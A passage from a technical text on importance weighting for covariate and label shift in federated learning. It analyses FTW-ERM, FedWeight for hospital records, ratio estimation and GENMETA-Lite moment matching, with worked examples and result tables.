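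The same issue arises when clients normalise raw inputs before passing them to the network. *Bridging Local and Federated Data Normalization in Federated Learning* (2025) compares clients that each use their own statistics with clients that share a common set. Models trained with local normalisation lost much of their accuracy when the clients' feature ranges did not overlap, and often failed to converge under feature skew. Common statistics continued to work well. This fits the two-hospital example, where local normalisation gave the same age a different value at each hospital.

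## Weighting each client's examples by density ratios

Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by a density ratio, so that examples from one distribution can stand in for examples from another. Unlike methods such as FedBN, which change how the network processes its inputs but give every example the same influence, it leaves the network unchanged. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues used this idea in a federated method called FTW-ERM. The weights can correct a gap between the training data and the target, but they also add noise, and under some shifts they only add noise.

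### One identity and its cost

Let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the densities of the inputs in training and in the target, and let $\bar\ell(x)$ be a model's average loss at input $x$. Under covariate shift, $\bar\ell(x)$ is the same in both distributions, so

$$\mathbb E_T[\ell] = \int p_T(x)\,\bar\ell(x)\,dx = \int p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\bar\ell(x)\,dx = \mathbb E_S[r(x)\,\ell], \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

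The weighted average loss on the training data is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target loss, provided that $p(y|x)$ stays the same and that training inputs occur wherever target inputs do. The second condition is needed because weighting cannot replace missing examples. Under label shift, as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains, the ratio depends only on the label and equals the label's probability in the target divided by its probability in training.

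In the regression with two clients, the density ratio for reweighting A's examples to match B's is $e^{2x}$. Its average over A's inputs is 1, but the average of its square is $e^4$, or about 55, because a few examples have very large weights. Half of B's inputs are above 1, so half of the total weight should fall on A's examples in that region, but only 2.3% of A's inputs are that large. About a sixth of the weight should fall on inputs above 2, where A has on average 1.35 examples in a thousand. About one in four samples of a thousand examples from A has none above 2.

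The effective sample size summarises how concentrated the weights are. For weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb E_S[r^2]}.$$

This is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average, if the loss is unrelated to the weights. By this measure, 1,000 examples from A count as about 18 examples from B.

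For normal distributions with variance 1 and means $d$ apart, weighting divides the effective sample size by $e^{d^2}$. A thousand examples count as 368 at $d = 1$ and as 18 at $d = 2$. At $d = 3$, it takes about 8,100 training examples to match one from the target. Only the total distance between the means matters, regardless of how many inputs shift. In the earlier linear regression with 100 inputs, a shift of length 2 raised the error bound for unweighted training by only 4%. Weighting for the same shift would divide the effective sample size by 55, so if the model is correct, weighting could do far more harm than the shift.

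### FTW-ERM

The name stands for federated importance-weighted empirical risk minimisation, where the empirical risk is the average training loss. Each client $k$ has a training density $p_k^{\text{tr}}$ and possibly a different test density $p_k^{\text{te}}$, while $p(y|x)$ is the same everywhere. The aim is a low average of the clients' test errors. To achieve this, the method minimises

$$F(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} r_k(x_{k,i})\, \ell(w; x_{k,i}, y_{k,i}), \qquad r_k(x) = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{K} p_l^{\text{te}}(x)}{p_k^{\text{tr}}(x)}.$$

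Client $k$ thus weights each example by the sum of all clients' test densities divided by its own training density. Let $R_l$ be the expected loss on client $l$'s test distribution. By the identity above, each client's term in $F$ has the expected value $\sum_l R_l$, so each client estimates the whole objective from its own data. The $K$ terms add up to $K \sum_l R_l$ in expectation, and the same model minimizes both this and $\sum_l R_l$. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues prove that the learned model converges to the best one for this objective as the amount of data grows.

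The proof assumes that every client's training inputs cover the test inputs of all clients. If they don't, each region of inputs counts once for every client that has training data there. With five hospitals as clients, a kind of patient that only one hospital sees would have a fifth of the influence it should have relative to a kind that all five see.

In principle these weights could also prevent client drift, since with unlimited data every client's weighted loss has the same minimum. If A and B are each tested on their own distribution, A's weights are $1 + e^{2x}$ and B's are $1 + e^{-2x}$. Both clients would then fit the pooled optimum, $y = 2$, and averaging their models would leave it unchanged. The paper does not use the weights this way. Its clients send the gradient of one batch at a time and the server takes the step, so client drift does not occur.

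FITW-ERM, the private variant, replaces the numerator with the client's own test density, which gives the weight $p_k^{\text{te}}(x)/p_k^{\text{tr}}(x)$. A client can estimate this ratio from its own data and sends nothing beyond what FedAvg requires. The variant's expected value is also correct, because client $k$'s term estimates $R_k$ and the terms add up to the same total. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a substitute that gives up the best global model in return for privacy. The two methods differ in that FTW-ERM uses A's examples to help fit the model to B's test inputs, while FITW-ERM relies on each client's own examples for that client's test inputs.

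### Estimating the ratio

Real clients do not know any of these densities. FTW-ERM estimates the ratios before training begins.

1. Each client sends the server a sample of unlabelled test inputs.
2. The server shuffles the samples together and sends the pool to every client.
3. Each client divides the inputs into bins. In every bin that contains some of its training examples, it divides the sum of the clients' test shares by its own training share. The largest result is its estimate of $\bar r_k$, the upper bound on its ratio.
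4. Each client trains a network to output the ratio at any input, and then uses these outputs as weights.

The network learns by least squares. Let $r_k$ be the true ratio and $r$ the network's output. Half of the expected squared error on the client's training inputs is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_k^{\text{tr}}\big[(r - r_k)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_k^{\text{tr}}[r^2] - \sum_{l=1}^{K} \mathbb E_l^{\text{te}}[r] + \text{constant}.$$

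The middle term follows from the weighting identity, because multiplying by $r_k$ turns a training average into a sum of test averages. The unknown ratio appears only in the constant, so the client can estimate everything else from samples.

A flexible network can exploit this loss. It can output enormous values at the pooled test inputs and small ones at the training inputs, and the estimated loss then falls without limit. To prevent this, the method takes a constant $C$ of about $1/\bar r_k$ and splits the loss differently:

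$$\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb E_k^{\text{tr}}[r^2] - C\sum_{l} \mathbb E_l^{\text{te}}[r^2]\Big) + \sum_{l} \mathbb E_l^{\text{te}}\Big[\tfrac C2\, r^2 - r\Big].$$

If $C$ is no larger than $1/\bar r_k$, the true value of the bracket cannot be negative. A negative estimate is therefore a sign of overfitting, and the method replaces it with zero. The remaining sum cannot fall below $-K/(2C)$, so the loss is now bounded below.

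The correction depends on a good estimate of the ratio's upper bound. For images, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues use clusters of similar inputs as bins. In a test on digits with a true maximum ratio of 20, the estimate rose with the number of clusters, from 10 with 10 clusters to 19 with 40, 31 with 100 and 207 with 500. Earlier work had found that overestimating the bound makes the estimated ratio much worse. For A and B there is no bound to estimate, because $e^{2x}$ has no maximum. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues also warn that the number of samples needed to estimate a ratio typically grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, unless the network suits the true ratio.

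Sharing the test inputs requires little communication. A thousand CIFAR-10 images take up 3.1 megabytes, whereas each client exchanges about 3.5 terabytes while training a standard network of 11 million parameters. The loss of privacy is more serious. Shuffling the inputs prevents clients from seeing who supplied each one, but the server can still trace them, and everyone can see the inputs themselves. The paper suggests instead sending synthetic inputs from a generative model, which the clients would first have to train.

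Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues also argue that weighting protects the training data, because an attacker would need to know the ratios to reconstruct examples from gradients. This protection is probably weak, since with a single example in the batch, a weight changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

### Inter-client shift alone

Suppose each client's test distribution equals its training distribution, so the only shift is between clients. If the server counts all clients equally, the expected unweighted loss is $\sum_k R_k$, which is the target, no matter how much the clients differ. FedAvg's usual averaging would give more weight to clients with more data, but a constant factor for each client corrects that without density ratios.

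FTW-ERM has the same minimum in expectation here, so its weights remove no bias, but they do add variance. *Efficient Multiple Importance Sampling Estimators* (Elvira, Martino and colleagues, 2015) shows that, when samples come from several distributions, dividing by the density of the whole mixture never gives more variance than dividing each sample by the density of its own distribution. When the target is the equal mixture of two clients, the first method gives every example the same weight, as in FedAvg, and the second is FTW-ERM. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues acknowledge that FedAvg is unbiased in this case, but they give a condition for two clients under which FTW-ERM would have the lower variance. The 2015 result implies that this condition can hold only if the two variances are equal.

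With 1,000 examples each from clients A and B, the weights $1 + e^{2x}$ and $1 + e^{-2x}$ reduce the effective sample size to 139, compared with 2,000 for unweighted training.

### Dividing by the pooled density

The theorem also suggests better weights when the target differs from the pool. Suppose A and B have 1,000 examples each and B alone is the target.

| Training data | Weight on A's examples | Weight on B's examples | Effective sample size |
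|---|---|---|---|
| B's only | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Both, each divided by its own density | $e^{2x}$ | 1 | 72 |
| Both, divided by the pooled density | $2/(1+e^{-2x})$ | $2/(1+e^{-2x})$ | 1,290 |

Dividing by each client's own density is much worse than discarding A's data, because a handful of A's examples dominate the average. *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2009) warns that very large weights from one source stay large after merging, however good the other sources are. The server could reduce A's total influence, but that would raise the effective sample size to at most 1,018.

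Dividing by the pooled density caps every weight at 2, since the pooled density is always at least half of B's. A's examples now add the equivalent of 290 examples from B. The cap depends on the target client's share of the data. It would be 100 if B held only 1% of the pool, and the weights may have no upper limit if the target client took no part in training.

To compute these weights, a client needs the other clients' training densities as well as the target density. Clients share only test inputs in FTW-ERM, so they would also have to share training inputs or a summary of them. They might keep most of the benefit by exchanging densities only within small groups. Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a target distribution in a simulation with 4,096 known sampling distributions. The mean squared error was 6.81 when they divided by the density of the distribution each sample came from,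 0.74 when they divided by the full mixture, and 0.76 when they used mixtures of random groups of 64. Clients would have to estimate their densities before exchanging them.

### The ridge-regression theorem

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues support FTW-ERM with a theorem on ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of the parameters. The theorem covers a single client with one-hot inputs, where every input belongs to one of several categories and the model has a separate parameter for each. Such a model is correctly specified, and without the penalty, weighting would not change it, because every example in a category has the same weight.

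With the penalty, suppose category $i$ has $\mu_i$ training examples, weight $w_i$, true parameter $\theta_i$ and probability $q_i$ in the target, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise. Rearranging the paper's formulas for bias and variance gives the category's contribution to the excess error:

$$q_i\,\frac{(\lambda/w_i)^2\,\theta_i^2 + \sigma^2\mu_i}{(\mu_i + \lambda/w_i)^2}.$$

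The weight only changes the penalty from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/w_i$. Categories that are more common in the target get a smaller penalty, which lowers their bias and raises their variance. Whether this helps depends on whether the original penalty was too large or too small for them.

The theorem gives a condition under which weighting does no worse than unweighted training, but the proof computes the weighted model's error under the target probabilities and the unweighted model's error under the training probabilities. The condition also requires every ratio to be below 1. If every category has training examples, this is impossible for the true ratios because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The theorem therefore offers little support for FTW-ERM, and its justification comes from the weighting identity and the experiments.

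### Results on clothing, photographs and coloured digits

The table gives the average accuracy over clients in the experiments of Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues.

| Data | Clients | FedAvg | FITW-ERM | FTW-ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, label shift | 5 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST, label shift | 2 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, label shift | 5 | 0.44 | – | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, label shift | 100 | 0.72 | – | 0.77 |
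| Colored MNIST | 2 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The largest gain comes from the first experiment, where the training and test data are extremely mismatched. About 95% of each client's training images belong to one class, and about 96% of its test images belong to another. The five classes that make up 98% of all test images account for only 3% of the pooled training images. FedAvg fits the training mixture of classes, and weighting corrects for its difference from the test mixture.

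FTW-ERM's average is 3 points higher than FITW-ERM's because it gives large weights to five times as many images from the five classes that dominate the tests. The clients together hold 850 of these training images, and FTW-ERM gives large weights to all of them. Under FITW-ERM, each client gives large weights only to the 34 images of its own main test class, for a total of 170.

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues call this label shift, but it is also covariate shift if each picture has only one possible label, because $p(y|x)$ then never changes. They use this assumption to calculate the exact ratios from the known class proportions. The Fashion-MNIST results therefore show how well weighting can work when the ratios are correct, but they do not test the estimator.

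Average accuracy can rise while accuracy at one client falls. In the two-client version, FTW-ERM raised accuracy at client 2 from 0.58 to 0.74 but lowered it at client 1 from 0.94 to 0.89.

In the test with 100 clients, every client again has different training and test classes, but these differences cancel out when the clients' data are pooled. Unweighted training therefore already targets the right distribution, yet FTW-ERM is 4 points more accurate. The likely reason is that only five clients take part in each round, and without weights each one pulls the model towards its own main class. Weighting makes each client's loss an estimate of the overall loss, so a round depends less on which clients the server picks. The paper does not test this explanation and reports no variation between runs for this experiment.

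Colored MNIST was meant to test covariate shift. Digits from 0 to 4 have the label 0 and the others have the label 1, and a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random. Each digit also has a colour that matches its label, except with a probability of 0.5 in client 1's training data and 0.2 in its test data. For client 2, this probability is 0.2 in training and 0.8 in testing, so colour is a good guide to the label in training but misleading in testing.

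This changes $p(y|x)$. A 7 in the colour that goes with label 1 has label 1 with probability 92% in client 2's training data, but only 43% in its test data. The best prediction for the same image has reversed, which is concept shift. Weights that depend only on the image cannot correct this, because they don't change the mix of labels for that image at each client. They can change how much each client's examples count for a given image, which may explain the improvement.

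A model trained on grey images cannot use colour, and its score of 0.68 is the upper bound in this test. FTW-ERM comes within 2 points of that score. The result suggests that the method can help when its assumptions are moderately violated, but it provides little evidence about strict covariate shift.

### Weights in overparameterised networks

A straight line can't fit a parabola everywhere, so the weights determine where it fits best. A network large enough to classify every training example correctly doesn't have to fit some examples at the expense of others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting such networks has little lasting effect. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after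 1,000 passes through the data most of the differently weighted networks behaved like unweighted ones. On average, 82% of them agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine starting points, which should raise agreement somewhat, but the weights clearly had no large effect by then.

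The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, explains why. A classifier's margin $m$ on an example measures how far the example is on the correct side of the decision boundary. For large margins, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. Once the network separates the classes, further training increases all margins without limit, so a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less. For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin whatever the weights are. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account that extends to deep networks.

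Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, reply that the loss is at fault, not the size of the network. They use a loss that falls like $1/m^\alpha$ for large margins $m$. Weighting an example by $w$ then has the same effect as dividing its margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$, and this effect persists as margins grow. In experiments with label shift and spurious correlations, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy. Based on their theory, they also recommend more extreme weights than the density ratio. If $\alpha = 1$ and one class has ten times as many examples as the other, the rarer class should have a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10.

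Another answer is to stop training early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four classes of digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common classes apart by step 40 but took 183 steps to do the same for the rare ones. With weights, it had made similar progress on all the distinctions by step 70. In their simplified model, both kinds of training eventually reach the same result, so the weights help only if training stops before then.

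Regularisation can also preserve the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty on the network's parameters restored part of it, as did batch normalisation, but the effect then depends on the strength of an unrelated setting. Losing the weights' effect is less of a problem when only the last layer of a network is retrained and has too few parameters to fit every example, which is the case *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies.

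The weights clearly had an effect in FTW-ERM's experiments, even though the experiments used cross-entropy. On Fashion-MNIST, each client went through its data about 50 times, compared with 1,000 times in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. The CIFAR-10 networks used batch normalisation and a small penalty on their parameters, and for the five-client test the paper reports the best accuracy reached at any point in training. Longer training without batch normalisation or the penalty might have erased much of the gain.

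### Unbounded ratios and partial weights

FTW-ERM's estimator assumes that the ratio has an upper bound. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption by estimating a different ratio first. They mix the training and target distributions and divide the target density by the density of the mixture. If the target has a share $\alpha$ in the mixture, the result, called the relative density ratio, is

$$\phi(x) = \frac{r(x)}{\alpha\, r(x) + 1 - \alpha} \le \frac1\alpha.$$

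For A and B with $\alpha = 1/2$, this is $2/(1+e^{-2x})$, the same as the weight based on the pooled density. But Liu and colleagues assume that labelled data come only from the training distribution, so they have to convert $\phi$ back into $r$. Near the upper limit of 2, a small error in $\phi$ causes a large error in $r$. For example, $\phi = 1.96$ corresponds to $r = 49$, and $\phi = 1.98$ to $r = 99$. They therefore truncate the estimate before converting it, at a threshold that depends on the sample size. They prove that, with enough unlabelled data, the final regression converges at a nearly optimal rate. However, converting even a perfect estimate without truncation would give $e^{2x}$, and A's 1,000 examples would still count as 18.

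Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, address both accuracy and variance. For an estimated ratio $\hat r$, the gap between the target loss and the weighted training loss is

$$\mathbb E_S\big[(r - \hat r)\,\ell\big] + \Big(\mathbb E_S[\hat r\,\ell] - \frac1n\sum_i \hat r(x_i)\,\ell_i\Big).$$

The first term comes from errors in the ratio and does not shrink with more labelled data. The bracketed part is sampling error, which a few large weights can inflate. Enabe and Provasi train a ratio network under the constraint that its weights average 1, as true density ratios do, and penalise the average squared weight. Their network gave lower target error than unweighted training and older ratio estimators. However, the error exceeded their guaranteed limit in one test, which they attribute to label shift in the data.

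Zhang and colleagues vary how much of the correction they apply by raising the ratio to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. For A and B, the weight $e^{2\gamma x}$ moves the mean of A's inputs from $-1$ to $2\gamma - 1$. The table shows the error of the straight line on B with unlimited data, and the effective size of a sample of 1,000 from A.

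| Power $\gamma$ | Mean after weighting | Squared error on B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 34 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 16.1 | 779 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 7 | 368 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 105 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 |

A power of 0.75 removes almost all of the avoidable error and leaves nearly six times as many effective examples as full weighting. The best power depends on the sample size, the noise and how wrong the model is, none of which the user knows exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit a model at each of several powers and average the models. They choose the average with a criterion that needs target inputs but no target labels. For a misspecified model, their average does as well in large samples as the best possible average. For a correct model, an added penalty moves the average towards unweighted least squares.

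Fermanian and colleagues give each client one weight for all its data instead of computing a ratio for each example. Under covariate shift, they can choose these weights by comparing only the clients' inputs, if the loss meets much the same condition as before. This prevents a few examples from getting extreme weights, but it can't change the mix of examples within a client. If A were the only source of labelled data for B, weighting A as a whole would leave the fitted line at $y = -2x$.

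## Reweighting patient records towards one hospital

FTW-ERM requires clients to share unlabelled test inputs, which hospitals can rarely do with patient records. In FedWeight, which Zhu, Bai and colleagues introduced in 2025, hospitals exchange density models instead. A density model is a function fitted to one hospital's records that estimates how common any given record is there. A source hospital can use the target hospital's model to work out which of its own patients resemble the target's and give them more weight in training.

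### What the hospitals exchange

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, describe the version with one target hospital as follows.

1. The target hospital and every source hospital each fit a density model to their own records.
2. The target hospital sends its density model to the source hospitals.
3. Each source hospital computes a weight for every one of its patients and trains the shared model with these weights.
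4. The target hospital combines the parameters of the source hospitals' models with a federated algorithm.

The weight is an estimated density ratio, $\hat p_T(x)/\hat p_k(x)$, where $\hat p_T$ is the target's density model and $\hat p_k$ is source hospital $k$'s. It multiplies the patient's loss in training. Suppose 10% of the source hospital's patients and 90% of the target's are over 65, and the hospitals are otherwise the same. Each older patient gets a weight of 9 and each younger one a weight of 1/9. Of 1,000 source patients, the 100 older ones have 90% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 123.

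Real records have many more features, and small errors in the density models add up. For a patient with 100 features, an error of 0.05 per feature in the logarithm of the ratio makes the weight wrong by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, if all the errors have the same sign. Sending a density model also doesn't guarantee privacy, because a very flexible one may nearly memorise unusual patients.

FedWeight also has a symmetric version for two hospitals without a single target. They exchange density models, and each reweights its own patients to resemble the other's. In the regression with clients A and B, given unlimited data, A would train towards B's line, $y = 2x$, and B towards A's, $y = -2x$. The server's average would therefore be the same as under FedAvg in every round. FTW-ERM avoids this swap because its weights give both clients the same optimum.

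### The size of the gain

*Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (2023) gives an idea of how much reweighting can help with medical records, although it does not use federated training. It reweights patients from before a shift to resemble patients from after it, then predicts heart failure. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more true cases with fewer false alarms. All three networks process a patient's history as a sequence.

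| Network | 360 days ahead, original | 360 days ahead, reweighted | 180 days ahead, original | 180 days ahead, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.573 ± 0.017 | 0.587 ± 0.015 | 0.668 ± 0.005 | 0.676 ± 0.007 |
| GRU | 0.578 ± 0.005 | 0.596 ± 0.006 | 0.672 ± 0.004 | 0.680 ± 0.004 |
| Dipole | 0.591 ± 0.002 | 0.597 ± 0.003 | 0.676 ± 0.002 | 0.678 ± 0.003 |

Every score rises, but by less than 2 points, and two of the six gains are smaller than the reported spread. Accuracy at 360 days rises by at most 0.3 points. The reweighted models also had an extra loss term that makes the network represent the two groups of patients similarly, so the weights may account for only part of the gains.

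### Whether $p(y|x)$ is the same at every hospital

The steps above need no outcomes from the target hospital, which helps if the hospital has few confirmed diagnoses. But without those outcomes, FedWeight has to rely on the assumption that the relation between records and outcomes is the same at every hospital. *A New Targeted-Federated Learning Framework for Estimating Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2025), which also uses density ratios, states this assumption explicitly.

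Predicting death or discharge can violate the assumption because hospitals may treat patients differently after the record is made. These predictions seem to suit the assumption better than diagnosis does, since the record comes before the outcome, but treatment also affects the outcome. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain set of test results die without a drug and 20% die with it. If one hospital gives the drug to 90% of these patients and another gives it to 30%, the death rates are 22% and 34% for identical records at admission.

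Coding can have the same effect. If a hospital records only 70% of its sepsis cases, a patient with a true risk of 20% has a recorded risk of 14%. Hospitals can also define outcomes differently, with one counting deaths within 30 days and another counting deaths before discharge.

How badly the assumption of a shared $p(y|x)$ fails depends on the outcome being predicted. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* tested models on four intensive-care databases from different hospitals and countries. A mortality model trained on one database was a good starting point for the others. A time-to-discharge model transferred very little, and training a new one locally worked as well or better. The study attributes this to differences in how each unit is run. Reweighting patients cannot correct such differences, because the same patient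 would be discharged at different times in different units. The mortality result is more encouraging, but it does not establish that $p(y|x)$ is the same across hospitals, since the best scores came after local retraining.

Common measures of accuracy can hide the problem. Li, Xiang and colleagues describe a Dutch study that used data from 16 hospitals to predict death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure. The federated model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.67, almost the same as the 0.68 of a model trained on pooled data. This area is the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so it stays the same if every predicted risk is too high by the same factor. The study also found that calibration, meaning whether about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% die, varied between hospitals. Differences in $p(y|x)$ could cause this, but so could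 covariate shift if the model is misspecified.

### A test with a few labelled patients

A target hospital with some known outcomes can separate these two explanations. Let $f(x)$ be any model's predicted risk, and let $y - f(x)$ be its error for one patient. If $p(y|x)$ is the same at both hospitals and $r$ is the true density ratio, then

$$\mathbb E_T[y - f(x)] = \mathbb E_S[r(x)\,(y - f(x))].$$

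This holds even if the model is misspecified. The test therefore compares the average error on labelled target patients with the weighted average error on source patients. Neither group should include patients used to train $f$. A clear difference means that $p(y|x)$ differs between source and target, or that the estimated weights are wrong. Either is a reason not to rely on the reweighted model.

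The test needs more patients than one might hope. Take the source hospital with 1,000 patients and an effective sample size of 123, and suppose the target hospital has 200 labelled patients and the risk is about 10%. The error for one patient then has a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of

$$0.3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{200} + \tfrac{1}{123}} \approx 0.034.$$

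At the usual 5% level, a difference would have to be at least about 7 percentage points to be significant. If the risk for the same records were 13% at the target hospital instead of 10%, the test would probably not detect it. Even with unlimited source data, the threshold would be about 4 points. Opposite differences can also cancel out, for example if the risk is higher for older patients and lower for younger ones. Testing each group separately would reveal this but would require more labels.

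The target hospital can also test each source separately. *Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Causal Inference Leveraging Effect-Measure Transportability* (2025) does something similar when estimating the effect of a treatment. It computes one estimate from the target's data alone and another from the target's data combined with one source's, then uses the gap between them to decide whether to keep that source. A strict limit on the gap reduces bias but leaves less data, so the estimate varies more.

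### Matching moments instead of densities

Some hospitals can share only summary statistics, such as means, variances and correlations. *GENMETA-Lite* (Norton, Kraft and colleagues, 2026) uses such summaries to combine regressions from several studies without sharing patient records. The main difficulty is that the studies measure different covariates.

Suppose an outcome rises by 1 for each unit of two covariates, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5. A study that measures only the first covariate finds a slope of 1.5, because the first covariate partly stands in for the second. In a linear model, the coefficients $\theta_s$ that study $s$ finds are related to the full set $\beta$ by

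$$\theta_s = A_s\beta, \qquad A_s = \operatorname{var}(X_s)^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(X_s, X),$$

where $X_s$ contains the covariates the study measured and $X$ contains all of them. GENMETA-Lite finds the $\beta$ that best reproduces all the studies' coefficients, giving precise coefficients more weight. It estimates $A_s$ from a reference population with every covariate, such as one from a national health survey. Covariate shift matters here because the reference population may differ from the study's participants. If the correlation in the study were 0.8, its slope would be 1.8, and a correction based on 0.5 would be wrong.

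To reduce this error, the method reweights the reference population separately for each study, using entropy balancing. This chooses the weights that stay closest to the original weights $q_i$ while matching the study's moments $m_r$:

$$\min_w \sum_i w_i \log\frac{w_i}{q_i} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\, c_r(x_i) = m_r, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Each $c_r$ is a function such as age, age squared or age times sex. The solution multiplies $q_i$ by the exponential of a weighted sum of these functions.

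Suppose a reference population has equal numbers of people aged 40, 50 and 60, and a study reports a mean age of 55. To match that mean, entropy balancing multiplies the weight by 2.30 for each ten-year step up in age. The last column of the table gives one possible age distribution in the study.

| | Reference | After balancing | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 | 33.3% | 11.6% | 20% |
| Aged 50 | 33.3% | 26.8% | 10% |
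| Aged 60 | 33.3% | 61.6% | 70% |
| Mean age | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Variance of age | 67 | 48 | 65 |

The shares of patients at each age still differ, even though the means now agree. Matching the variance as well would make the shares agree, because with only three ages the mean and variance determine them. With continuous or numerous covariates, many different distributions have the same means and covariances. The remaining differences do not affect GENMETA-Lite's correction, which uses only covariances, but they could affect a neural network that predicts risk.

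Weights based on measured covariates also cannot correct the relation between measured and unmeasured covariates. If a study records current body weight but not body weight in early adulthood, the correlation between the two has to come from the reference population. Reweighting records by current body weight does not change how early body weight depends on it.

### Results for GENMETA-Lite

Norton and colleagues simulated five studies, with 8,000 to 50,000 participants and ten covariates, and a reference population of 5,000. The studies and the reference population differed in age, sex, smoking and some correlations. The table gives the average absolute bias of the coefficients as a percentage of their true values, the average standard deviation in the same units, and the mean squared error in thousandths. In the simple average, each coefficient is the precision-weighted average over the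 studies that measured its covariate.

| Outcome | Method | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Simple average | 20.5 | 3.8 | 16.4 |
| | Unweighted reference | 5.8 | 9.4 | 1.95 |
| | Balanced reference | 5.6 | 16.5 | 4.20 |
| | Balanced, with each study's covariances | 3.2 | 16.8 | 3.69 |
| Yes/no | Simple average | 21.6 | 9.1 | 15.3 |
| | Unweighted reference | 15.6 | 13.4 | 5.44 |
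| | Balanced reference | 16.3 | 20.3 | 7.03 |
| | Balanced, with each study's covariances | 13.6 | 20.7 | 6.14 |

Balancing alone hardly changed the bias and greatly increased the variance. Bias fell only when the method also used each study's own covariances for the covariates that study had measured. Norton and colleagues consider this version the best of the three and recommend it as a low-risk default. Yet the unweighted reference had the lowest mean squared error for both kinds of outcome, so in these simulations the added variance outweighed the reduction in bias.

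The increase in variance is unsurprising. Age had a mean of 50 and a variance of 80 in the reference population, but a mean of 62 and a variance of 5 in one study. Matching age alone would reduce the effective size of the reference population from 5,000 to about 690. For yes/no outcomes, most of the bias arises because GENMETA-Lite assumes a linear model, and the bias was already 16% without any shift.

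Norton and colleagues also applied the method to breast cancer risk in five cohorts with 313,851 women. They compared the resulting coefficients with those from an ordinary regression on 75,343 women with complete records in the largest cohort, the Women's Health Initiative. The two sets agreed well on average, with a slope of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.06). But the Women's Health Initiative supplied 38% of the participants, so some agreement was inevitable. All the women were also non-Hispanic White and at least 50 years old, which limits the shift between cohorts.

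Good balance on the matched covariates is also not evidence that moment matching has removed the shift, because the method makes their averages equal by design. *FedECA* (2023) compares moment matching with weights based on propensity scores (each patient's probability of belonging to one treatment group, estimated from all covariates together). Both methods kept the groups' average covariates similar at medium and high levels of shift, while the unweighted comparison did not, but comparing averages cannot detect what moment matching leaves uncorrected.

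### Modelling covariate and label shift together

GENMETA-Lite assumes that the covariates have the same effects in every study. Huang, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift*, allow one kind of change in $p(y|x)$. They combine individual records from one population with summary statistics from another and relate the two distributions by

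$$p^*(x, y) \propto w_X(x)\, w_Y(y)\, p(x, y).$$

If $w_Y$ is constant, this is covariate shift. If $w_X$ is constant, it is label shift. When both vary, $w_X$ cancels out of the conditional distribution:

$$p^*(y|x) = \frac{w_Y(y)\,p(y|x)}{\sum_{y'} w_Y(y')\,p(y'|x)}.$$

For a yes/no outcome, this multiplies the odds by the same factor for every patient, which in logistic regression changes only the intercept. In the earlier example of chest films, the factor is $(0.20/0.80)/(0.01/0.99) = 24.75$. For a patient with the shadow, the odds rise from 1:11 at the first hospital to 2.25:1 at the second. A target hospital would have to estimate only this factor, which takes far fewer labelled patients than training a new model.

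The model does not cover every difference between hospitals. If one hospital treats only its sickest patients differently, the odds change only for those patients. No choice of $w_X$ and $w_Y$ can reproduce this change, because it depends on $x$ and $y$ together.

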